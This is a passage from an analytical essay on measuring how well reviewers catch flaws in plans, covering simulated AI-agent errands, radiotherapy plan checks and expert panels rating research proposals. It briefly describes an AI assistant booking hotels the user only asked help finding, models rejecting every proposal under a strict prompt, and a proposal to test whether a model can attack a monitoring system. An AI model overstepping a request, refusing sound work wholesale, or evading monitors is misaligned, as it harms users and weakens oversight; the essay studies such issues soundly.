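The checker can only compare a plan with the written description, which may be wrong. In an example that Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o to copy, the description places "robot2" in room 1. The only robot in the problem is "robot1", and the sample plan begins by moving it out of room 2, so a strict checker would reject the first step. This is probably just a typo in the starting position, but a similar error would be much harder to spot in a description of a hospital.

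### What the simulated service leaves out

In the flight errand, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday but asks for a flight out tomorrow morning and a return tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the user will miss the meeting. A careful human assistant would ask about the date. The AI's plan didn't include this question, but it was rated 5, and the simulated airline issued the tickets in 98% of the automatic runs. A participant who objected to the date would therefore usually be marked wrong by both standards.

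Besides the route mistake, the plan for Japan has a similar problem. It books hotels, although the user asked for help finding them. A real traveller might lose a deposit on an unwanted booking, but the simulated booking costs nothing. In the television repair sample run, the assistant submitted the same repair request twice. A real repair company might ignore the duplicate or send two technicians, and the simulation cannot show which.

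Small choices by the programmers can also decide whether a plan succeeds. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) studied which record an AI model looks up first when it has no plan to follow. In a simulated shop, GPT-5.6 Luna started with a particular customer order 96.7% of the time when that order was at the top of the list, and never when the researchers reversed the list. The assistant planning the trip to Japan may likewise have chosen the first route only because it was listed first. If so, listing the correct route first would have turned most of the failures into successes without any change to the plan.

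### Who writes the success criteria

For each errand, He and colleagues wrote a reference sequence of actions and used it to judge both the plans and the runs. The success rate depended heavily on how strictly they applied it. For the television repair, when participants could correct the assistant's actions but not the plan, only 12% of runs matched the reference sequence exactly, but 42% counted as successful when the researchers allowed harmless extra actions.

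In newer studies, AI models often do some of the judging. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to write the plans, play the customer and judge some of the success criteria. It was also one of the models that carried out the plans. They acknowledge that its errors in these roles could be correlated. Aghzal and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to judge all three models, including itself, and it ranked best. They checked some of its judgments by hand.

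It is safer if people who did not write the plans set the criteria before any runs. Those people should include someone who would use the service, since a traveller is more likely than a programmer to ask about the date of the meeting.

### Several executors and many runs

To separate a flawed plan from a poor executor, researchers can give the same plan to several executors. Li and colleagues ran 40 tasks with three models, repeating each combination three times with two different plans and with no plan, for a total of 1,080 runs. With one set of plans, the success rates were:

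| Executor | Airline tasks | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.8% | 84.4% |

A reviewer who approved the airline plans would look more than twice as good if Luna carried them out as if Gemini did. Gemini did best in the shop, so it was not a worse executor in general. Giving the same executor the other set of plans changed its airline success rate by less than eight percentage points, which is unsurprising because the two sets differed only in what to look up first, and neither contained a deliberate flaw.

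A study of reviewers would need a further comparison, between the original plan and a version that corrects the alleged flaw:

effect of the flaw = success rate of the corrected plan − success rate of the original plan

For the currency errand, researchers could split the overloaded step in two and run both versions of the plan with each executor. If splitting helped only assistants limited to one action per step, the objection would be right for those assistants and unnecessary for others. For the trip to Japan, a better executor should succeed with the original plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) used a related method with AI agents that fix software. They removed, added or reordered steps in the agents' plan and measured how often the agents still solved the problem.

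The number of runs also matters. He and colleagues ran each plan automatically 63 times, enough to show that the failures in Japan were not bad luck, but they used only one executor. Li and colleagues used three executors but ran each combination only three times. A plan that works half the time will fail all three runs in one case out of eight. With 50 runs of each version, researchers could usually detect a flaw that lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, but not one that lowers it by five. A flaw that causes harm in one run out of a thousand would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 runs.

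## Radiotherapy plans checked before treatment

A hospital that treats thousands of patients may come across rare flaws that a few dozen simulated runs would miss. Radiotherapy departments record the errors that staff find in treatment plans, and researchers have used these records to estimate how often the professionals who check the plans catch errors.

### From prescription to first dose

Radiotherapy aims high doses of radiation at a tumour while limiting damage to healthy tissue. An oncologist marks the area to treat and prescribes a total dose, measured in grays, and a number of daily sessions. Planners then work out how the patient should lie, where each beam should enter the body and how much radiation the machine should release. These instructions are the plan, and the radiographers who operate the machine are its executors. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment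 planning* (2018) cites an estimate of about 270 steps between the first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

A medical physicist reviews the plan before the first session. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (2021), a US minimum standard, makes physicists responsible for this review and recommends that other staff also check high-risk items. The physicist looks for planners' errors, such as using the wrong scan, aiming at the wrong point, calculating a dose that the doctor did not prescribe, leaving too thin a margin around the tumour, or telling the radiographers to move the patient in the wrong direction.

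### Counting the errors that surfaced

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, used three years of reports from one institution's incident system. They selected near misses that could have been severe or critical, then kept only the errors that physicists had a chance to catch.

| Events | Number |
|---|---|
| Potentially severe or critical near misses | 522 |
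| Arose before the physicist's review | 356 |
| The review caught them or could have caught them | 180 |
| Actually passed through the review | 125 |
| Physicists caught them at the review | 47 |

Reviewers caught 47 of the 125 detectable errors that reached them, a hit rate of 38%. Another 55 detectable errors never reached the review, presumably because someone had already found them.

This figure depends on what counts as detectable. For each error in that group, Gopan and colleagues named the check that had caught or could have caught it. For 39 of the 180, the check was verifying the isocentre, the point around which the machine rotates. Tying each error to a check makes the judgment less arbitrary, but hindsight bias may still affect it. If 25 of the 78 missed errors were not really visible at the review, the hit rate would rise to 47 out of 100.

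In an earlier study, *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) assessed only what each check could catch. They examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported voluntarily. For the 292 with high potential severity and a sample of 30 milder ones, they judged which of 15 common checks could have detected the error. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63%, more than any other single check, and seven checks together could have detected 97%.

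These percentages assume that staff carry out every check perfectly, so the comparable figure from Gopan and colleagues is the 51% of errors (180 of 356) that the review caught or could have caught, not the 38% hit rate. It is easy to mistake one kind of figure for the other. *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022), for example, cites the 63% as the share of errors that physicists actually detect.

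Neither study can provide a false alarm rate, because incident reports describe errors and not the sound plans that physicists questioned. Without that rate, researchers cannot calculate discrimination (d′).

### The same job with planted errors

Members of the same research group also tested physicists on errors they had planted. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, built six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, chosen from incident records for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment, and at least six of them saw each chart. They caught the errors in 67% of 113 opportunities (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%), but the rate varied greatly with the type of error:

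| Planted error | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the image used to position the patient | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Isocentre misplaced in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The gap between 67% and 38% does not necessarily mean that physicists do worse in daily work. The two studies used different mixes of errors, and a chart with more wrong doses and fewer wrong scans would raise the hit rate even if the reviewers were no better. Physicists may also read more carefully when they know someone is studying them.

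The result also depends on whether reviewers must explain the problem. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Simulated Errors in Mock Radiotherapy Plans* (Gopan, Kalet and colleagues, 2016), every physicist noticed when a plan had failed a quality-assurance test, but fewer than 20% reported the error that had caused the failure.

### Errors that never enter the count

An incident study can include a physicist's miss only if somebody later finds the error. The hit rate it measures is therefore:

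measured hit rate = errors caught at the review ÷ (errors caught at the review + missed errors that someone found later)

The denominator of the true hit rate also includes the errors that nobody found. If the physicists in the 2016 study had missed another 75 visible errors that nobody found later, the hit rate would be 47 out of 200, or 24%, instead of 38%.

This bias can make a careless clinic look good. Suppose that physicists at two clinics each catch 40 of 100 visible errors. At the first clinic, later checks find 50 of the remaining 60, so its measured hit rate is 40 out of 90, or 44%. At the second clinic, later checks find only 10 of the remaining 60, so its measured hit rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The physicists are equally good, but those at the second clinic score higher because their colleagues overlook more of the errors they missed.

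Unreported catches have the opposite effect, making the measured hit rate too low. A physicist who spots a wrong dose may simply ask the planner to correct it without filing a report. If physicists in the 2016 study had caught another 50 errors without reporting them, their hit rate would have been 97 out of 175, or 55%. We cannot tell from the reports alone which of the two biases is larger.

Errors in treatment plans can stay hidden for years. *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes a British hospital that began using planning software in 1982. Staff kept correcting some doses by hand for the patient's distance from the radiation source, with a physicist's approval. Nobody realised that the software already made this correction. Patients received between 5% and 35% less radiation than prescribed, and staff noticed only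 in 1991, when plans from a new computer system did not match the old ones. The mistake affected the calculations for 1,045 patients, 492 of whom had tumour recurrences that investigators could attribute to it. The IAEA notes that too little radiation causes no recognisable symptoms, so the patients' reactions did not reveal the error. These plans all went ahead, so their results could be observed, unlike those of rejected plans. Even so, a study of incident reports in 1990 would have missed every one of these errors.

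Checking approved plans again can reveal errors that reviewers missed. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, ran a program on 159 plans that physicists had already approved and radiographers had begun to use. It found at least one error in about 37% of them. Semeniuk and Wroe report that the manual review had been effective against severe errors such as a wrong dose, but it missed mistakes in contours, patient shifts, imaging and naming. Many were minor, such as scheduling two kinds of positioning image when the doctor had ordered one.

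The program also found errors in about 49% of 463 plans that no physicist had yet reviewed. The two groups contained different plans, so the difference between 49% and 37% does not measure how many errors the physicists caught. To measure that, researchers would have to run the program on the same plans before and after the review, and withhold the first results from the physicists until they had finished.

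### Software that learns from past plans

Some newer checking programs learn what a normal plan looks like from a hospital's own records. If researchers then treat those records as correct when they score the program, any unnoticed errors in them become part of the reference standard.

Thropp, Hepel and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*, tested a program that compares a new prescription with similar past ones. They used 240 simulated anomalies and 120 real past prescriptions, which they counted as normal. They then showed an oncologist 60 prescriptions that the program had flagged, 20 real and 40 simulated, without saying which were which. The oncologist found the flags on five of the real prescriptions justified or at least worth reviewing, although the program's score had counted them as mistakes. He also judged four of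 the simulated anomalies to be normal, although the score had counted flagging them as a success.

Fan, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review*, trained a neural network to compress and then reconstruct the details of ordinary plans. If the network reconstructs a new plan badly, the plan is unusual and the program issues a warning. The researchers set the warning threshold so that the program caught every anomalous plan, and at that threshold it also flagged 10% of normal plans. At that rate, the whole collection of 558 normal plans and 18 anomalous ones would produce about 56 false warnings and 18 correct ones.

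Fan and colleagues defined the 18 anomalous plans as plans that follow clinical guidelines but have unconventional settings, such as two beams placed very close together. These plans were not necessarily wrong, so the test measures how well the network finds unusual plans. The network would treat a common mistake, repeated for years like the double correction in Britain, as normal.

### Estimating what everyone missed

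Capture-recapture offers a way to estimate the number of errors that nobody found. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. For plans, two reviewers check the same set separately, and researchers count how many errors both of them found:

estimated total = (errors found by the first reviewer × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both

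Suppose the first physicist finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second found 6 of the first physicist's 12, which suggests she catches about half of all errors. Since she found 10, there should be about 20 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the physicists found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so they both missed about 4.

The estimate also corrects the two physicists' hit rates. The first physicist's rate falls from 75% of the 16 known errors to 60% of the estimated 20, and the second's falls from 63% to 50%. Mills's method of planting errors in computer programs uses the same reasoning, with the planted errors in place of the first reviewer's findings.

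Ordinary incident reports rarely provide the necessary data, because staff correct an error as soon as they find it, so the next person cannot find it too. Researchers would need to give both physicists the same uncorrected plan, keep their findings apart until both had finished, and then have someone correct the plan before treatment. They would also need to confirm that each finding was a real error. Three of the physicists tested by Court and colleagues objected to many correct margins, and counting such objections as errors would make the estimate meaningless.

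### When reviewers share a blind spot

The formula assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no easier for the other to find than any other error. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the plans also contain ten subtle errors that neither physicist finds. The physicists still find 12 and ten errors, with six in common, so the formula still gives 20, but the true total is 30. Even if each found a different one of these subtle errors, the estimate would rise only to about 24 (13 × 11 ÷ 6). If the physicists instead specialised in different kinds of error, they would find fewer of the same errors and the estimate would be too high.

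Some reviewers miss errors because they are not in the habit of checking for them. Two of the five physicists in the study by Court and colleagues never commented on the margins around the treatment area, so they missed all four margin errors. One of them began to question margins only after the researchers drew attention to the issue. A capture-recapture estimate based on these two physicists' original reviews would have left out the margin errors, however closely the two agreed about everything else.

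Working separately does not prevent two people from making the same mistake. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* describes a case in Edinburgh in 2015. A doctor prescribed 20 grays to a patient's neck, half from each side. About 82.6% of the radiation at the skin would reach the target, so each side of the neck needed 12.1 grays at the skin:

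20 ÷ (0.826 + 0.826) = 12.1

The radiographer who planned the treatment divided by 0.826 without also halving the dose, and got 24.2 grays for each side, twice the correct amount. A second radiographer, working at another desk without discussing the case, used the same method and made the same error. Both rarely planned this kind of treatment, but the calculation seemed simple, so neither consulted the written procedure.

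Checking software then showed that their figure was 100% too high. The staff believed that the program handled this type of treatment badly, so they doubted its result instead of their own calculation. Someone, whom the Scottish Government investigators could not identify, doubled a dose entered in the program, and the two results then agreed to within 1%.

AI models can also share blind spots. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors, most of which were large, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. These were single calculations with correct inputs, which are much easier to check than a complete treatment plan.

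Nusrat then gave six of the models 20 worked calculations that left out a correction for distance, which made the radiation output 3% to 6.5% too high. Three strong models caught the omission every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught it three times, GPT-6 Luna four times and gpt-oss-120b twice. If gpt-oss-120b's two catches were among Sonnet's three, capture-recapture with these two models would estimate three errors (3 × 2 ÷ 2) when there were 20. Luna accepted 16 of the 20 calculations that omitted the correction, even though it applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations.

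Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing reviewers who work differently. Nusrat cites professional guidance that the second check of a dose calculation should use its own algorithm and data. For whole plans, a physicist and a checking program should share fewer blind spots than two physicists trained in the same department, though they may still share some. None of the physicists who reviewed the mock charts noticed the wrong CT scan, and Semeniuk and Wroe's program leaves that check to a physicist.

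## Research proposals judged by expert panels

Nobody can check the worth of a research proposal by repeating a calculation, as they can with a radiation dose, so some studies treat expert opinion as the correct answer. Experts can judge any proposal within minutes, even one that nobody will ever carry out. But they often disagree, and they can be wrong even when they agree.

### Scoring, discussing and scoring again

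*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One was to test whether an AI model that has worked inside a monitoring system can attack it more successfully than one that has only read a description of it.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (as good as a full-time safety researcher's). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in two pairs. Partners discussed their disagreements, then each revised their own scores. Counting both stages, each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal.

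The final test consists of pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues used one researcher's revised scores to determine which proposal in each pair she preferred, and the AI model has to pick the same one. The researchers were therefore choosing the better proposal rather than looking for flaws, and both proposals in a pair may be flawed. The format does remove the problem of the decision threshold, because strict and lenient judges must both choose one of the two. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

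### From 53% agreement to 77%

Baig and colleagues checked how reliable these preferences were by comparing them with the scores of the other two researchers, who had judged the same proposals but not taken part in the same discussion.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other two researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
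| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It seems to have helped when researchers were highly confident, but the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 80%. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion had an effect beyond averaging.

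Baig and colleagues raised the agreement rate from 68% to 77% by changing which pairs of proposals they used. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and they also paired proposals that answered different questions, which gave them many more pairs to choose from. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. The agreement rate depends on which pairs they dropped to meet this limit. It ranged from 70% to 82% when they chose most of the dropped pairs at random.

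Often no single researcher in the other discussion groups had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore picked a researcher at random for each proposal and treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. Their summary of the study also reports a more common measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement on this measure was 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

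We should expect a gap between the two measures. If one researcher always scores a point higher than another, they will still prefer the same proposal when each scores both. But if the lenient researcher scores only the worse proposal and the strict one scores only the better, a one-point difference between the proposals disappears. So the 77% is probably a little lower than the rate at which two researchers would agree, though the 50 pairs may also have been easier.

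### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 92 pairs. On average, the models agreed with the researchers on 52% of pairs, with the worst at 41% and the best, Claude Fable 5, at 60%. With so few pairs, even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time.

Stronger evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it reached 69% on pairs that answered different questions. On pairs that answered the same question, it scored only 31% when it could see the question. The researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but Fable 5 relied mainly on that in about half of its explanations for these pairs.

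Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%. A model can score below chance through bad luck or because it consistently chooses based on something the researchers do not care about, as Fable 5 did on the same-question pairs.

The comparison with people is also uneven because the researchers discussed the proposals with a partner before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone.

### What filtering for agreement removes

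Baig and colleagues could make 353 comparisons after the discussions, but only 65 involved a strongly confident researcher, so filtering for strong confidence removed more than four in five. Some of what it removed was error. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of them, both had found the text confusing in 6%, and one did not know about earlier work in 9%.

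23% of the disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. Another 21% arose because they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In one discussion, a researcher preferred the simplest of three proposals because it would lay the foundation for later work. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. Neither had misread anything, and they agreed to disagree.

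If a study drops proposals that experts disagree on or feel unsure about, it keeps the ones that are easiest to judge. A reviewer's score is then a poor measure of how well she handles disputed plans, where a second opinion may be most useful. The study probably also loses more of the unusual proposals, since fewer researchers will feel confident about them.

Filtering also gave a few people most of the influence over the answers. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, and three researchers supplied 79. A model can do well on such a test by learning what those people like. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of earlier ratings, the models often used simple rules about individual researchers, such as that one was a conservative scorer who mostly gives threes. Seeing the earlier ratings raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to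 41%.

Researchers could instead keep the disputed cases and report them separately. Baig and colleagues did this for two models on their 92 pairs. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the comparison scores supported the label, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where most of them went against it.

### The same proposals with two sets of labels

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, had AI models give a verdict on each proposal instead of choosing between two. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from qualities such as presentation. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed, then labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped those in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the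 hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results. The final collection has 1,099 proposals, of which 641 are sound and 458 unsound.

The conference reviewers had read the finished papers, so they could object to problems that don't appear in a proposal, such as a badly run experiment. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

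Twelve AI models wrongly approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals when scored against the conference labels and 64.8% when scored against the labels of experts who saw only the proposal. Nearly all of this difference comes from the choice of proposals and not from the labels. The first figure covers all 1,099 proposals and the second only 327, and the conference labels give 65.3% on those same 327.

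The percentages in the paper's tables are precise enough to work out how often the two sets of labels agree:

| | Experts: sound | Experts: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Conference reviewers: sound** | 69 | 50 |
| **Conference reviewers: unsound** | 17 | 191 |

They agree on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 79.5%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because both groups called most of the proposals unsound. If each group had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed about 56.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

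kappa = (0.795 − 0.565) ÷ (1 − 0.565) = 0.53

The experts were stricter than the conference reviewers, rejecting 50 of the 119 proposals that those reviewers had found sound. The full papers may have contained details or results that would have settled the experts' doubts, or the conference reviewers may have let good results distract them from a weak design.

These counts also let us score the experts as reviewers, treating the conference labels as the truth. Their hit rate is 92% and their false alarm rate is 42%, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. None of the 12 models did as well on the same proposals. The experts may be better judges of soundness, or they may share habits of judgment, right or wrong, with the people who produced the labels, since both groups trained in the same field. The models may lack those habits.

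### A stricter prompt moves the threshold

A false approval is a missed flaw, so a false approval rate of 74.0% means a hit rate of 26.0%. Ho and colleagues tried to raise the hit rate with a stricter prompt, which told the models to call a proposal unsound unless there was clear evidence of rigour. The false approval rate fell to 19.9%, but the models also approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals, down from 91.8%.

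The table restates these results as hit rates and false alarm rates, using the conference labels. We calculated d′ from the published rates.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | Standard | 26.0% | 8.2% | 0.75 |
| Average of 12 models | Stricter | 80.1% | 63.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 28.2% | 2.8% | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stricter | 72.2% | 33.6% | 1.01 |
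| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 64.6% | 25.4% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | Stricter | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With the stricter prompt, the models caught more flawed proposals because they objected to more proposals of every kind. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The average d′ fell, though this is only a rough measure because it comes from averaged rates. There is no sign that the stricter prompt made the models better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

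Other summary scores can rise even when d′, which measures how well a model tells sound proposals from unsound ones, falls. Ho and colleagues use macro F1, which averages a model's performance on the two kinds of proposal and so gives lower scores to models that do well on only one. With the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's macro F1 rose from 60.2 to 69.1 because its mistakes were more evenly balanced, but its d′ fell. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 caught more than twice as many unsound proposals as Opus did, but Opus had the higher d′.

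Ho and colleagues also planted errors in 100 sound proposals by replacing the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions, for a d′ of about 3.1, three times its score on the real proposals. A study that used only these planted errors would have greatly overstated GPT-5.4's ability to review real proposals.

Some of the false approvals included a correct criticism. One unsound proposal claimed that a new way of processing speech would need less computing power, but it listed no measure of computing power. GPT-5.4 pointed this out, called the omission important, and approved the proposal anyway. A study that scored reviewers on the flaws they named would have given GPT-5.4 credit for this, although the conference reviewers mainly complained about unfair comparisons and missing analyses.

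### Experts tested against results

Unlike the previous two studies, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) can show whether the experts were right, because it compared their predictions with experimental results. Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of methods that researchers had already tested against each other in published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. In each pair, the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks counted as better. Student annotators checked the collection in four rounds and found errors in 2.5% of the labels in the last round.

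To compare their AI system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing. They recruited five researchers for each topic, most of whom had published on it, and took the majority's choice. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The AI system combined a search tool for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 older pairs.

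| Judge | Correct out of 45 | Share | 95% confidence interval (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that their system beats the experts by a large margin, but 45 pairs are weak evidence for this. The experts could be somewhat better than chance, and the system could be hardly better than chance. If the two were equally good and made their mistakes independently, a gap of seven or more pairs in either direction would still appear about one time in five. The system did face a harder test, because it judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times. It also scored 77% on a much larger set of 1,585 pairs, and it chose correctly for 21 of 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out.

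Wen and colleagues also report that the experts' accuracy rises to 60.0% when they count only the best expert on each topic. But they chose the best experts by their scores on the same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people flipping coins would be right about 69% of the time, so the 60.0% is no evidence that any of the experts had skill at this task.

### Agreement without accuracy

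The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. This sounds like a meaningful consensus, but each expert's own vote helps to form the majority. Suppose five people flip coins instead of reading the pairs:

| Vote | Probability | Share who agree with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 20/32 | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 10/32 | 80% |
| 5 to 0 | 2/32 | 100% |

Weighting each share by its probability gives the average:

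(20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1) ÷ 32 = 0.6875

Because each person's vote counts toward the majority, five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 68.75% of the time, only about six percentage points less than the experts did. To avoid this inflation, researchers can compare each expert with the majority of the others, or compare experts two at a time.

The remaining agreement does not mean that the experts were right, because people who read the same papers learn to prefer the same kinds of ideas. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, and found that the experts often wrongly predicted it would win. If all five experts are impressed by complicated mathematics, they will make the same mistake, and adding a sixth expert with the same preference would not help.

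Accuracy at predicting which method will win also differs from accuracy at finding flaws, because a proposal to compare two methods can be well designed whichever one wins. The experts' 22 correct choices show that experience in a field does not guarantee good predictions about it, but they do not show that the panels in the other two studies misjudged the soundness of proposals.

### Models trained on leaderboards

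Results can also supply far more examples than a panel can. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. They left out pairs with very similar scores. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, a model had to choose correctly in both orders to get a pair right. A small model, Qwen3-8B, got 77.1% of the test pairs right after training on the others, while GPT-5 got 61.1% without such training. Guessing at random each time would succeed on about 25% of pairs, so GPT-5 did much better than chance.

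It is less clear how well this skill transfers to new topics. On pairs from fields other than language processing, the trained model got 45.7% right and GPT-5 got 46.0%. Mule and colleagues also trained a version of the small model to explain its choices. It got 67.5% of the pairs in Wen and colleagues' collection right, compared with 51.4% for untrained GPT-4.1 and 77% for Wen and colleagues' own trained system on nearly the same collection.

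A leaderboard is an imperfect reference standard too. Newer methods usually score higher than older ones, so a model can do well by guessing which idea is more recent. Mule and colleagues found that most of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version's explanations for its choices often included the phrase "more recent", although the descriptions of the ideas contained no dates. A reviewer with this habit would be little help in choosing between two new proposals.

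### How a perfect reviewer fails

Suppose an expert panel judges 100 plans, 30 of them flawed. Its hit rate is 0.7 and its false alarm rate is 0.1, which is probably better than most panels manage.

| | Panel objects | Panel approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Sound plans | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Suppose a perfect reviewer flags exactly the 30 flawed plans, but researchers score her by the panel's verdicts, so the panel's mistakes are counted as hers. She flagged 21 of the 28 plans the panel objected to, so her hit rate appears to be 21 ÷ 28 = 0.75. She also flagged 9 of the 72 plans the panel did not object to, so her false alarm rate appears to be 9 ÷ 72 = 0.125.

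The table adds three other reviewers. The second is better than the panel, and her mistakes are independent of the panel's. The third copies the panel's verdicts, and the fourth does the same but reverses one in ten at random.

| Reviewer | True hit rate | True false alarm rate | Hit rate by panel | False alarm rate by panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Better than the panel | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
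| Copy of the panel | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Careless copy | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The careless copy is worse than the panel in every respect, yet it appears to beat the perfect reviewer.

If researchers know how good the panel is, they can partly correct for this. When a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the panel's, the panel shrinks the gap between her hit rate and her false alarm rate by a fixed factor, which here is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Dividing by that factor restores the true gap:

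true gap = (hit rate by panel − false alarm rate by panel) ÷ 0.625

For the second reviewer, the unrounded rates give 0.531 ÷ 0.625 = 0.85, which is her true gap (0.90 − 0.05). For the exact copy, the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6. A gap cannot exceed 1, so this result shows that the reviewer shares the panel's mistakes. A reviewer who shares only some of those mistakes might still get a believable number.

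To use the correction, researchers need the panel's true hit rate and false alarm rate. They could estimate these by including some plans with planted errors, but the panel may find planted errors more easily than natural ones, as GPT-5.4 did.

If the panel is no better than chance, no correction is possible. Baig and colleagues came close to this situation when they asked researchers to choose between AI-written proposals and reworded human ones. The researchers chose each kind about half the time. Baig and colleagues attributed this mostly to noise, rather than to the proposals being equally good, because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time.

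### When the panel knows less than the planner or reviewer

The distortion grows when the panel misses most of the flaws. Suppose an AI model writes plans that are too technical for the panel to fully follow, and the panel's hit rate falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The panel now objects to six flawed plans and seven sound ones, and approves 24 flawed plans and 63 sound ones. Scored against the panel's verdicts, a perfect reviewer would have a hit rate of only 0.46 (6 ÷ 13) and a false alarm rate of 0.28 (24 ÷ 87). A developer who chose a reviewer by these scores would reject the perfect one in favour of almost any that imitated the panel.

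A model that understood AI safety better than the ten researchers did would likewise lose a point on every pair where it was right and they were wrong. A higher score can show that a model has got better at predicting those researchers' preferences, but not that its judgment has become better than theirs.

Researchers can reduce the problem by letting the panel reassess the plan after reading the reviewer's objection, since recognising a flaw is often easier than finding it. The oncologist in Thropp and colleagues' study did this for flagged prescriptions. However, a panel that cannot follow the plan may accept a persuasive but false objection. Researchers could check for this by including some objections they know are wrong.

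### Why researchers still use panels

Baig and colleagues argue that human judgment must serve as the ground truth for the research tasks that are hardest to verify. The alternatives also have faults. *TastyBench*, another test of whether AI models can recognise good research, uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations instead of a panel, but its creators suspect this is a flawed proxy.

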